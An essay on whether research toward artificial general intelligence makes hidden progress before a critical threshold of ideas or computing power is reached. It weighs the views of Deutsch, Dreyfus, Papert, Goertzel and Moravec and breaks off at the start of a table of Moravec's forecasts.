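# Does research on general AI make progress before a critical threshold is reached?

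## What the question asks

A general artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have tried to build one since the 1950s, with little to show for most of that time, and they disagree about what the work has achieved. The physicist David Deutsch, in an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades and that nobody could program a general AI any better than Alan Turing could have. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) argued in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that two-thirds of a general AI may be as useless as two-thirds of a brain, so poor results along the way need not mean that the builders are on the wrong path.

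Both sides accept that the results up to then were poor. They disagree about whether there is a threshold, meaning a level of some input, such as ideas or computing power, below which general AI does not appear and above which it does. They also disagree about what research achieves while the field is still below that threshold.

### General and narrow AI

A narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, give two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but moving it to insurance work would have required new programming and new hand-scored data, which Adams and colleagues compare to operating on a person's brain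 each time he meets a new sort of task. The field's founders wanted to build general AI, but after many attempts most of their successors settled for narrow AI.

What "general" requires is much less settled. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use. Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) quote and criticise in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Surveys of experts commonly define it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose comparing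 a system with a representative sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. Deutsch requires the ability to create new explanations, and holds that anything with that ability is a person.

These differences change what counts as progress. A program that takes over most bookkeeping is progress under the economic definition but not under Deutsch's. Even people who agree on a list of abilities can disagree about how to combine the scores. Suppose a system scores 80 out of 100 on eight abilities and zero on two others, and a year later scores 90 on the eight and still zero on the two. Its average has risen from 64 to 72. But someone who thinks a mind missing two abilities is not general might multiply the ten scores instead, which gives zero in both years. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses an adjustable parameter for how much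 strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and finds that much of the apparent progress toward AGI consists of narrow strengths, whose importance an average overstates.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an example. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, critics and defenders largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence. The dispute about thresholds is not only about definitions, however, because two people could share a definition of AGI and still disagree about whether research done in 1975 brought it any closer.

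### Three things "fruitless" can mean

Someone who calls research below the threshold fruitless may mean that it produces no useful systems, that it brings the goal no closer, or, more modestly, that it may be bringing the goal closer but nobody can tell. People shift between these claims without noticing, usually from "it doesn't work" to "it has got us nowhere".

A lack of useful results does not show that research has made no progress. Visible progress is improvement in what systems can do or in their test scores, while latent progress is a real reduction in the remaining work that does not yet show. For example, a bridge carries no traffic until the crew lays the last span. An inspector who counted crossings would record zero both the day before work began and the day before it ended, even though the crew had done almost all of the work by then. That work was latent progress, because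 it brought the bridge closer to completion before anyone could use it.

Goertzel and Wigmore similarly imagine a human-level general AI that needs ten components. With all ten it works, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They call this idea cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on many parts working together. The number ten is illustrative, and they admit that no theorist has a list of the parts.

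Research can also produce useful systems without bringing general AI any closer, which is roughly how Deutsch sees chess programs, search engines and chatbots. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarising a talk of his, lists the claim that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." If he is right, repeated successes are as poor a guide as repeated failures to how far away general AI is.

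The bridge comparison is too favourable to AI research in one respect. The engineer knows how wide the river is and how many spans the bridge needs. A researcher in general AI has no such plan and may be working in the wrong direction. The comparison shows that latent progress is possible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular programme has made some.

The remaining, more modest complaint is that nobody can tell whether research on general AI is making progress. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that it may be fairly simple to recognise a finished human-level system (it could graduate from a university, for example) but that measures of partial progress remain "controversial and problematic". In their earlier essay, he and Wigmore suggest a reason. They suppose that, for any single task, someone can build a simple special-purpose program that beats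 an incomplete general system, because parts designed to cooperate with many others are harder to make and work less well on their own. If so, any test of partial progress will favour the special-purpose program. One proposed test is to send a machine into an unfamiliar house to make a cup of coffee. Some researchers think that only a system far along the path to general AI could pass, while others expect that a clever team could build a narrow system that would.

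Goertzel and Wigmore offer this argument as plausible and say they have not proved it, but the difficulty they were trying to explain has lasted. Fifteen years later, Burnell and colleagues still begin by saying that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI, and they find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. They propose measuring many faculties at once, with test items that the systems have not seen. That would make it harder for a one-task program to look general, but it would not help measure progress on a half-built system of the kind Goertzel and Wigmore imagine, which would score badly on everything until it was nearly complete.

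### What the threshold might be, and who reaches it

People have proposed at least five kinds of threshold. Deutsch thinks that an idea is missing, perhaps just one. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, thought that the missing ingredient was computing power, which he estimated was short by a factor of about a million. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that a program needs a great deal of everyday knowledge before it can learn quickly by itself. Goertzel and Wigmore think the threshold is a complete, or nearly complete, set of working parts. The fifth is a feedback threshold, the point at which AI contributes enough to AI research to keep the research accelerating by itself. Moravec's essay contains an early version of this idea, since he expected gains from faster machines to improve the systems that researchers were using.

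These proposals compete, and the people who made them knew it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, answered Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well enough. But a person can believe in more than one threshold, and McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

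It matters who supplies the missing input. If computing power was the only thing missing, the chip industry supplied it, for reasons that had little to do with AI, and the AI researchers of 1976 could have stopped work until it arrived without delaying progress. That would be the strongest case for calling their work fruitless. But even then, the researchers and their backers had some influence on the date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about one million instructions per second for decades, until around 1990, while the price of that much power fell steeply. In the 1970s he had estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together enough chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars, but nobody funded it. When a field reaches a computing threshold depends on both the price of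 chips and how many of them someone is willing to buy, and promising research is one reason people buy more.

The other inputs come from different sources. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected their own staff to spend about two person-centuries entering the knowledge by hand, so on their view each working day brought the goal a little closer. The missing idea could come from outside AI. Deutsch regards the whole problem as philosophical, in which case engineers may contribute nothing to it. A complete set of parts can hardly come from anyone except the people who build the parts and make them fit together. The case for earlier work is strongest with feedback, because the AI system that crosses the threshold is itself a product of earlier research.

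### A short chronology

Five episodes recur in the argument.

- 1956. A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, describes "artificial intelligence" as a brand that its inventors devised to win funding for the event.
- The 1970s. Funders grew sceptical, and many histories record a general collapse, the first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this. As he told the podcast network TWiT, money became scarce at a few elite laboratories (MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon) while membership, conference attendance and the international spread of the field all grew.
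- The 1980s. Governments and companies poured money into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Lenat began Cyc, his attempt to give a machine common sense by hand, in 1984. The boom ended late in the decade, and Haigh, in a further column for Communications of the ACM, dates the real AI winter from then and gives it two decades.
- 2012. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a great many numerical weights, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of the field had neglected this approach for much of its history.
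- The 2020s. Large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, turned out to handle many tasks for which nobody had specifically built them, and general AI became once more a goal that large companies announce in public.

### What depends on the answer

A funder who wanted general AI in 1985 would have spent her money differently depending on which threshold she thought research had to reach. If an idea was missing, she should have paid a few theorists and closed most of the laboratories. If computing power was missing, she should have bought machines or saved the money until they were cheaper. If general AI needed a complete set of parts, she should have funded the whole programme through years without progress, because half a set would be almost useless. The advice still varies. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature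 on any definition because the intermediate capabilities it would depend on are not ready, and that researchers should work on those first.

She would also have had to discount some of what researchers told her. Moravec complained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that his colleagues had stopped mentioning how weak their computers were, partly from wishful thinking and partly from fear that funders would decide AI was impractical. One result was that they kept working with underpowered machines.

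The answer also affects how much twenty years of poor results should lower confidence in a programme. In an example with invented figures, a funder gives a programme even odds of being on a sound path, and an unsound programme would look bad after twenty years 95% of the time. If a sound programme would usually have something to show by then, and would look bad only 30% of the time, the poor record should cut her confidence from 50% to about 24%. But if progress stays latent until the end, a sound programme would look bad perhaps 90% of the time, and the same record should lower her confidence only to about 49%. The two cases differ only in their assumption about latent progress.

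Funders have gone wrong by trusting visible results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field sidelined neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Patience is risky too. Goertzel and Wigmore write that they would celebrate a convincing measure of partial progress if anyone found one. Until someone does, almost no result, however bad, would give a funder who fully accepts their argument a reason to stop.

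## The view that a missing idea makes earlier work irrelevant

A funder who wanted a reason to stop could have found one in the work of Deutsch, or of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s. The strongest form of the claim is that general AI depends on an idea nobody has had, and that the chess programs, translation programs and robots researchers have built without it don't contain any part of it. On this view, the remaining work is the same as it was in 1950 and will stay the same until somebody has the idea. Research so far has made no latent or visible progress, so it can't be counted as a partly finished version of general AI.

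Dreyfus himself compared AI research to alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He imagined an alchemist who has made quicksilver and many beautifully coloured solutions, and who thinks it petty to mention the lack of gold. Furnaces could never have turned lead into gold, because that requires changing the atomic nucleus. But alchemists left chemists their stills, their acids and a long record of what reacts with what, and the physicists who eventually made tiny quantities of gold from other elements needed chemistry to identify it. One could say that alchemy brought the making of gold no closer, or that it brought it slightly closer in a way no alchemist had imagined.

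Dreyfus mainly argues that nobody had good grounds for claiming progress toward general AI, while Deutsch makes the bolder claim that there was no progress.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus took his central argument from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, and quotes him at length. Researchers in that field made quick progress in their first year, and many came to feel that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion, because the many problems they had solved were the easiest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

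Asia Times (2020) retells his best-known example, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A human reader knows that "pen" here means an enclosure for a child, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. A dictionary gives both meanings but not the size of toy boxes. The early successes had come from putting dictionaries into computers, and a bigger dictionary would not have helped with this sentence.

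Bar-Hillel thought the translation work had some value. He complained that its sponsors could have had partly automated translation, whose principles everybody already understood, but had learned to wait for full automation instead. By Dreyfus's count, five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research in ten years.

Dreyfus saw the same pattern across AI. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic. That year Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The three men's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, claimed in 1960 that almost no expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this did not happen.

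Four decades later Dreyfus applied the same argument to a robot. Rodney Brooks of MIT had built simple machines that behaved somewhat like insects, and he then planned with the philosopher Daniel Dennett to build a humanoid, Cog, that would speak and handle objects. Dreyfus reports in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that Cog met none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him privately that the team had been making progress on every goal, but more slowly than expected because it had too few graduate students. Dreyfus instead blamed the assumption that human intelligence lies on the same continuum as an insect's, so that anything added to the insect counts as progress toward the human. His brother, who worked at RAND, had joked in the early days of AI research that this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a flight to the moon.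 Dreyfus says that Bar-Hillel called this way of thinking the first-step fallacy when the research was just beginning.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An early success counts as progress toward general AI only if the path it lies on continues to general AI.
2. Whether the path continues is the very thing in dispute.
3. So nobody can settle the dispute by pointing to the success.

This seems right, and it refutes much of what researchers said at the time. In 1958, while their chess program was still full of errors, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would be enough to produce important theorems and aesthetically significant music. They were assuming that the same approach would keep working.

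The first-step fallacy shows only that early success doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. Progress may still have taken place. If the path does continue, the early success was a step along it, even if nobody could prove that at the time. By 2012 Dreyfus was going further, arguing that since AI might not even be possible, talk of incremental progress toward it might make no sense. If AI is impossible, then nobody is getting closer to it, but the first-step fallacy gives no reason to think that it is impossible. A critic who treats a stalled project as proof that the path was closed makes the reverse of the mistake of treating early success as proof that it was open.

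Early success can still be some evidence that a programme is on a sound path. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and that sound paths produce an impressive early result 95% of the time. If unsound paths do so 80% of the time, because the easy problems come first on any path, an early result should raise her confidence to only about 54%. If unsound paths do so just 20% of the time, it should raise her confidence to about 83%. Dreyfus's history is best read as an argument for the 80% figure, and so for the smaller increase. The argument is not decisive, because a path that has stalled for ten years looks the same as a dead end.

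The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon makes the question look more one-sided than it is, because everybody knows that trees stop short of the moon, but nobody in 1965 knew how far chess programs could go. A forum post called *The Mountaineer's Fallacy* gives a variant in which a climber regards Everest as a good start on a trip to the moon. The climber does get about nine kilometres closer, out of 384,000, but the example shows that a convenient measure of distance can have nothing to do with the work that remains. The history of flight provides a real case. In 1900 balloons had gone much higher than any rocket, so anyone measuring progress by altitude would have backed the balloon, but rockets eventually reached the moon. The rocket builders of 1900 had not been wasting their time, even though their machines were less impressive than balloons.

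Dreyfus therefore needed a separate reason for thinking that the path AI research was following stopped short of general AI, and he had one. A program that stores a great many facts must find the few that matter in its current situation. Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, together with the facts that are normally relevant in each. But the program would then need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and so on without end. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that something was seriously wrong with the whole approach.

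In his 1972 book on the subject, Dreyfus wanted to rule out every program that a digital computer could run, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books was not persuaded that he had. People get by without an infinite series of rules, so something about human life stops the regress. Dreyfus agreed, but he gave no reason why scientists could never explain what that something is. Until he did, the reviewer saw no reason why a programmer could not model an adequate version of it in a machine. If Dreyfus was right about stored descriptions, he had ruled out only one method.

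### What an outsider can see

The angriest reply came from Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting nearly every technical fact wrong. Much of the memo is invective, but it also raises the serious question of how anyone measures progress in a field like this, and why a philosopher who reads old anthologies should be able to see it.

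Papert's best example is a robot arm at MIT. Dreyfus had observed that the arm took minutes to pick up a block and concluded that the outlook was poor. Papert explained that the delay came from the electronic eye. The experimenters had chosen it despite its slowness because it could look at any point on demand, which made programs easy to write and change. They were studying methods of machine vision, and could buy a faster eye once they had settled on one. They cared about how many milliseconds each method took to analyse the picture, which timing the arm would not reveal.

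Papert made the same point about aircraft. Earlier designers had tried to build aircraft that were stable by themselves, but the Wright brothers deliberately built one unstable enough for a pilot to control. Spectators at Kitty Hawk could not see this achievement in a first flight that lasted twelve seconds. Papert thought Richard Greenblatt's chess program had a similar strength that was hard to see, since Greenblatt had designed it so that programmers could easily understand and modify it. As a field matures, people who could not build the finished product also contribute to it, such as metallurgists in aviation, and an outsider who counts only finished products will see stagnation.

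Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later article by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost badly. He replied that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

Papert shows that poor performance is weak evidence of no progress, and that Dreyfus had drawn large conclusions from small, early, badly debugged programs. He does not show that those programs lay on a path to general AI. The Kitty Hawk comparison assumes that they did, because a twelve-second flight is undisputedly already flight. Dreyfus was asking whether a chess program was likewise a brief instance of general intelligence, or whether building one was like climbing a very tall tree to reach the moon. His loss to a chess program did not answer that question, and neither did Deep Blue's later win over the world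 champion.

Another weakness of Papert's appeal to expert judgement is that the experts had made the predictions Dreyfus was mocking. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had built the first mechanical dictionary and then grown disillusioned with machine translation, took a more balanced view in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that Dreyfus interpreted painfully slow progress as a sign of impassable barriers, when progress on very hard problems might normally be that slow. The record up to 1972 fitted both interpretations, and Oettinger expected new evidence from AI, psychology or neurophysiology to decide between them some day.

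### Deutsch's missing idea

Papert listed four possible kinds of barrier to building an intelligent robot: limits on what any finite machine can do, a lack of theory, a lack of money, and a lack of talented people. He thought the main ones were money and people. In his view, intelligence came from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so an intelligent system would have to be big. The failure of a one-man project on a borrowed computer therefore meant very little. He had no patience with people who thought the only barrier was a lack of theory and expected intelligence to follow from some undiscovered special property.

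Deutsch's 2012 essay, in the abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, comes close to the position Papert was dismissing and makes a much better case for it. Deutsch begins by arguing that general AI must be possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything a physical object does, and a brain is a physical object. So he cannot accept Dreyfus's 1965 conclusion that significant advances in the hardest areas must wait for an entirely different sort of computer. He thinks existing computers are adequate, but we don't yet understand what to program.

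Deutsch holds that the special property is the ability to create new explanations, and that it differs in kind from everything else that programs do. In *Creative blocks*, the full version of the essay, he adds that nobody can specify this ability the way programmers specify other functions. A programmer writing a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can say in advance which output is correct for every input. This is impossible when the desired output is an explanation that nobody has found yet, because writing down the correct output would mean already having the explanation.

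Chess programmers cannot write down the best moves in advance, but their programs still find good ones. The rules of chess define winning, so the programmers can specify the test without knowing the answers. If chess were raised as an objection, Deutsch could reply that science has no such rules. Judging an explanation takes more explaining, and scientists sometimes change their minds about what a good explanation looks like. Deutsch asserts more than he proves that this makes the task different in kind, rather than a harder case of the same kind.

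On this view, no list of behaviours defines general intelligence, because the same behaviour can come from a system that understands and from one that does not. Deutsch points out that programmers could easily make a computer pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses a mirror to learn something about its own body, but that the result would be a fairly useless gadget. Apes also learn useful behaviour from one another, he says, without understanding what it is for. Deutsch also does not treat AI as an early form of AGI. A summary of one of his talks, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, includes the claim that as a computer program AI is the opposite of AGI.

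Deutsch takes his account of how explanations arise from the philosopher Karl Popper. On this account, scientists guess at theories and then criticise them, rather than extracting them from data. Evidence serves only to test theories, according to the introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Deutsch therefore considers it hopeless in principle to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, and he compares the attempt to curing infections by balancing the bodily humours.

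In "Creative Blocks", David Deutsch argues that only a single idea may be missing. Humans can create explanations and, he says, apes cannot, so whatever gives humans this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that the answer "cannot be all that difficult".

The DNA comparison shows at most that the gap between a chimpanzee and a human is small. It shows nothing about the gap between an empty computer and a human, because the distinctively human genes act on a brain that already sees, remembers, moves a body and learns from others. Similarly, the last line of a long proof may be short, but the rest of the proof is still necessary. If general AI needs something like an ape's abilities plus one idea, then decades of work on vision and memory have reduced the remaining work, even though no one has had the idea. Deutsch could reply that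 a program able to create explanations could work out for itself whatever else it needed, and so would not need to start with an ape's abilities. But then the comparison with apes is no longer evidence of how long that program would be.

### Jumps and the work before them

Deutsch had described sudden leaps in capability the year before, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, under the name "the jump to universality". His main example is number systems. The simplest is a tally, with one mark for each sheep. Roman numerals are a great improvement because single symbols stand for five, ten, fifty and so on, up to M for a thousand. But writing a million takes a thousand Ms, which is tallying again, and adding a symbol for ten thousand only postpones the problem.

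Positional notation, in which a digit's value depends on its place, can represent every whole number with just ten different digits. A million takes seven digits. For a large number *n*, Roman numerals need at least *n*/1000 symbols, while positional notation needs about log₁₀ *n*. A small change in the rules took the system from a limited range to an unlimited one, with no stage in between at which it was, say, 80% universal. Deutsch thinks minds are like this. A program either can create explanations of any kind or it cannot, so he does not expect to find a program that is half a person.

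If Deutsch is right, visible progress toward general AI may be impossible until the very end, but his own example suggests that the work before the jump can still be useful. Whoever invented positional notation already had written numerals and the idea that one symbol can stand for a whole group of things. Deutsch himself presents these jumps as happening to systems that people have been gradually improving, often for local purposes and with no thought of universality. Some of the earlier effort did lead nowhere, since inventing Roman symbols for ever larger numbers would never have produced positional notation. Whether the work before a jump was useful preparation therefore depends on the particular case.

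The computer is another of these jumps, and its crucial idea came before some of the technology needed to build it. In 1835 Charles Babbage designed a machine that would have worked much like a modern digital computer, using punched cards and making decisions based on its earlier results. According to Dreyfus, Babbage had no quick way to represent digits and had to use cogwheels, and the machine was never built. Howard Aiken completed the first practical one in 1944 with about 3,000 telephone relays. The idea had gone unrealized for a century partly for lack of a good electric switch, which telephone engineers had developed for their own purposes.

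The phrase "no progress whatever" is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's own reasoning that general AI needs a universal computer, which implies that the people who built computers brought it closer. He can reply that they were not doing AI research, and that the six decades he refers to begin after Turing had worked out the theory. That is a fair defence of the sentence as he wrote it, but it limits his claim to one group of researchers. By his own reasoning, the broader claim that nothing done before the missing idea can bring general AI closer is false.

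### Goertzel's answer

Goertzel replied to Deutsch the same year. He agreed that general AI had produced little but disagreed about why. He argued that computers were still weak compared with brains, that general AI had received very little funding compared with narrow AI, and that making many components work together is hard. If these reasons explain the lack of results, there is no need to suppose that the whole field rests on a philosophical mistake. He also rejected the demand that a theory come first, arguing that a person can paint a beautiful picture without a theory of beauty.

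The painting comparison is a good reply to Deutsch's claim that, without Popper's philosophy, no one can even begin to guess what an AGI program must do. People often make things they cannot explain. Evolution supports Goertzel's point even better, because it produced human intelligence without any theory.

But a painter can see that the sky on a half-finished canvas is wrong and change it. Trial and error works without a theory only if the person can tell a better attempt from a worse one, but Goertzel holds that a half-built general AI may give almost no sign of how well the work is going. Evolution doesn't help his case either, because every intermediate animal had to survive, so natural selection could act at each stage. The harder it is to see partial progress, the more a builder needs a theory to work out which parts belong. Deutsch has the stronger argument on this point, though it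 would be stronger still if he could supply the theory. He admits that getting rid of the field's misconceptions would not by itself produce the answer.

### Whether ruling things out is progress

If an approach fails, researchers at least know not to try it again. How useful that is depends on what else they might try. Suppose there are 100 possible approaches, exactly one works, and nobody has any idea which. A researcher who tries them one at a time should expect to need about 50 attempts. After 40 failures, 60 approaches remain and she should expect to need about 30 more. Nothing works yet, but she has made latent progress by shrinking the remaining search by 40%.

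Deutsch would reply that the right approach was never among the 100. He thinks the field's failures share a cause, a mistaken view of how minds create knowledge, and that researchers usually keep that view when they change projects. If so, the forty failures all repeat the same mistake and have not narrowed the search.

Deutsch cannot dismiss failures altogether, because he follows Popper, who held that knowledge grows by "trial and the elimination of error". On that view, a refuted approach should count as a gain. Deutsch can reply that a failure eliminates an error only when somebody works out what the error was, and that AI researchers have mostly explained their failures away. Dreyfus complains directly that AI, unlike a science, does not face up to its failures and learn from them. His example is the Cog project. As far as he knew, nobody connected with it had published an account of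 why it failed.

This may well be a fair criticism of particular laboratories, but it does not support the claim that the work was bound to be useless, since researchers who learn nothing from a failure could have learned something. Some did learn, including Brooks, who built his insect-like robots after criticising earlier machines that were designed to plan every movement from a stored description of the world. Dreyfus himself calls the change "an important advance", although he thinks Brooks then avoided the problem of relevance rather than solving it. He also quotes Brooks wondering whether "we simply do not get it" and whether the whole field needed to think differently, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal to learn.

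Dreyfus could still say that an advance in method is not an advance toward human-level intelligence. His practical advice was in a similar spirit. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (White, 2019), he held in 1965 that researchers could do nothing "directly" toward machines with human-like intelligence, and should instead aim for a partnership in which computers did what they were good at and people did the rest. The word "directly" allows for work that helps by accident, as the telephone relay did.

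Machine translation is the hardest case for the view that nothing accumulated. It was the most complete failure on Dreyfus's list, but as the New York Review of Books notes, it revealed how much a machine must know about the world to make sense of a simple sentence, which people had badly underestimated. Deutsch's remark that nobody had become any better than Turing at programming an AGI could be true in the sense that nobody could do it at all. But a researcher who knows the box-in-the-pen example will not spend ten years improving the dictionary, as many able people were about to do in the early 1950s.

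## The view that research must wait for enough computing power

Hans Moravec thought the poor results came from slow computers rather than a missing idea. In the early 1970s he was a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, writing programs that judged distance by comparing two camera images. He later recalled that the laboratory's computer did this far more slowly than a pair of eyes, so it had to be much further from doing the work of a whole brain. In a 1976 essay, he blamed this shortage of computing power for much of what had gone wrong in the field.

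Moravec also doubted that ideas were the main shortage, because clever behaviour has evolved several times. He describes a film in which an octopus works out how to uncork a bowl with a lobster inside. The last ancestor that octopuses share with us had little more than a simple net of nerves, so their cleverness evolved separately from ours. If natural selection has produced such abilities repeatedly, engineers should be able to produce them too. This is weaker evidence for general AI than for clever machines, since no octopus has a general intelligence like a person's.

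### The estimate

Moravec compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the computer that most AI laboratories used in the 1970s. He chose vision because physiologists understood its first stages fairly well. His unit of comparison was one simple operation on a picture of a million points, such as subtracting the local average brightness to bring out detail.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. The eye can process about ten images a second.
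2. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation. If the cortex works as hard as the retina does, it applies about a thousand operations to each image, or 10,000 a second.
3. A tightly written PDP-10 program took at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, about a sixteenth of a million. A million points would therefore take 160 seconds.
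4. So one second of human vision would take the PDP-10 about 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million seconds.

He then cut the figure by a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone. For the whole nervous system, he instead counted 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again found a gap of about a millionfold.

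These figures are rough, because the vision estimate depends on the guess that the cortex works like the retina, and the other estimate treats a neuron as a simple switch. But the gap was so large that the laboratories would still have had far too little computing power even if the figures were off by a factor of a hundred.

Moravec thought the gap would close quickly. In 1976, a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, and he estimated that a million of them would match a brain. A million dollars therefore bought only a thousandth of the computing power he thought necessary. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in five years and by another factor of ten in the next five, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy enough.

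### How slow computers distort research

Moravec claimed that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which would work if a computer could run enough steps. Computers were too slow for this, so researchers looked for methods that needed fewer steps, often with no evidence that any existed. They also spent time making their programs run faster. Programs were easier to write in Lisp, the usual language of AI research, than in machine code, but Moravec estimated that they needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

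Moravec called the search for methods that need less computation an "honorable scientific endeavor", but a slow way to get the job done. Calling the work slow is a much weaker claim than calling it fruitless. An efficient method, if one exists, is still useful on a faster machine. Moravec complained that researchers with more computing power could have tried several computationally demanding methods, seen which worked, and then made the best one more efficient. He also accused leading figures in the field of snobbery, because they wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with a few laws to discover and easy engineering afterwards. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had first looked for universal laws of rocket construction.

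### Thirty years at the same speed

AI laboratories still did not have the necessary computing power by 1986. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), defence money gave AI researchers the use of $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. They had million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. The moves to cheaper machines cancelled the improvements in hardware, so AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990.

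Moravec (1998) says in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful over the same thirty years. The number of AI research groups had grown, so they divided the money among more machines. He also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early computers should have been powerful enough.

Computer chess offers a suggestive but rough comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the period because chess brought them publicity. Chess programs improved steadily, from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion's level in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. But chess was also an easier problem to work on,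 because every tournament shows whether a program has improved.

After 1990 the computing power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that read print, recognised speech and drove cars across country followed. In the late 1980s, at 10 MIPS, programs that read printed letters relied on hand-built shape detectors. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings, which would have been hopeless on a 1 MIPS computer.

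Moravec says that research on intelligent machines "marked time" for thirty years. But he also writes that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting", which implies that some of that research was latent progress that became useful once computers were fast enough. His list of what computers could do at each speed is also evidence against a single threshold for all useful results. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 a moving grey patch and at 100 a road. He compared growing computer power to a flood that slowly covers a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social skills on the peaks. On this picture, general AI still needs a certain amount of power, but visible progress comes long before computers reach that level.

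### How the forecasts moved

By 1998 Moravec had a better way to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by this estimate matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

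Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, were nearly equal at chess, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

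In 2004 Moravec reviewed how his forecasts had changed.

| Time of forecast | Operations per second to match a brain | What he expected |
|---|---|---|
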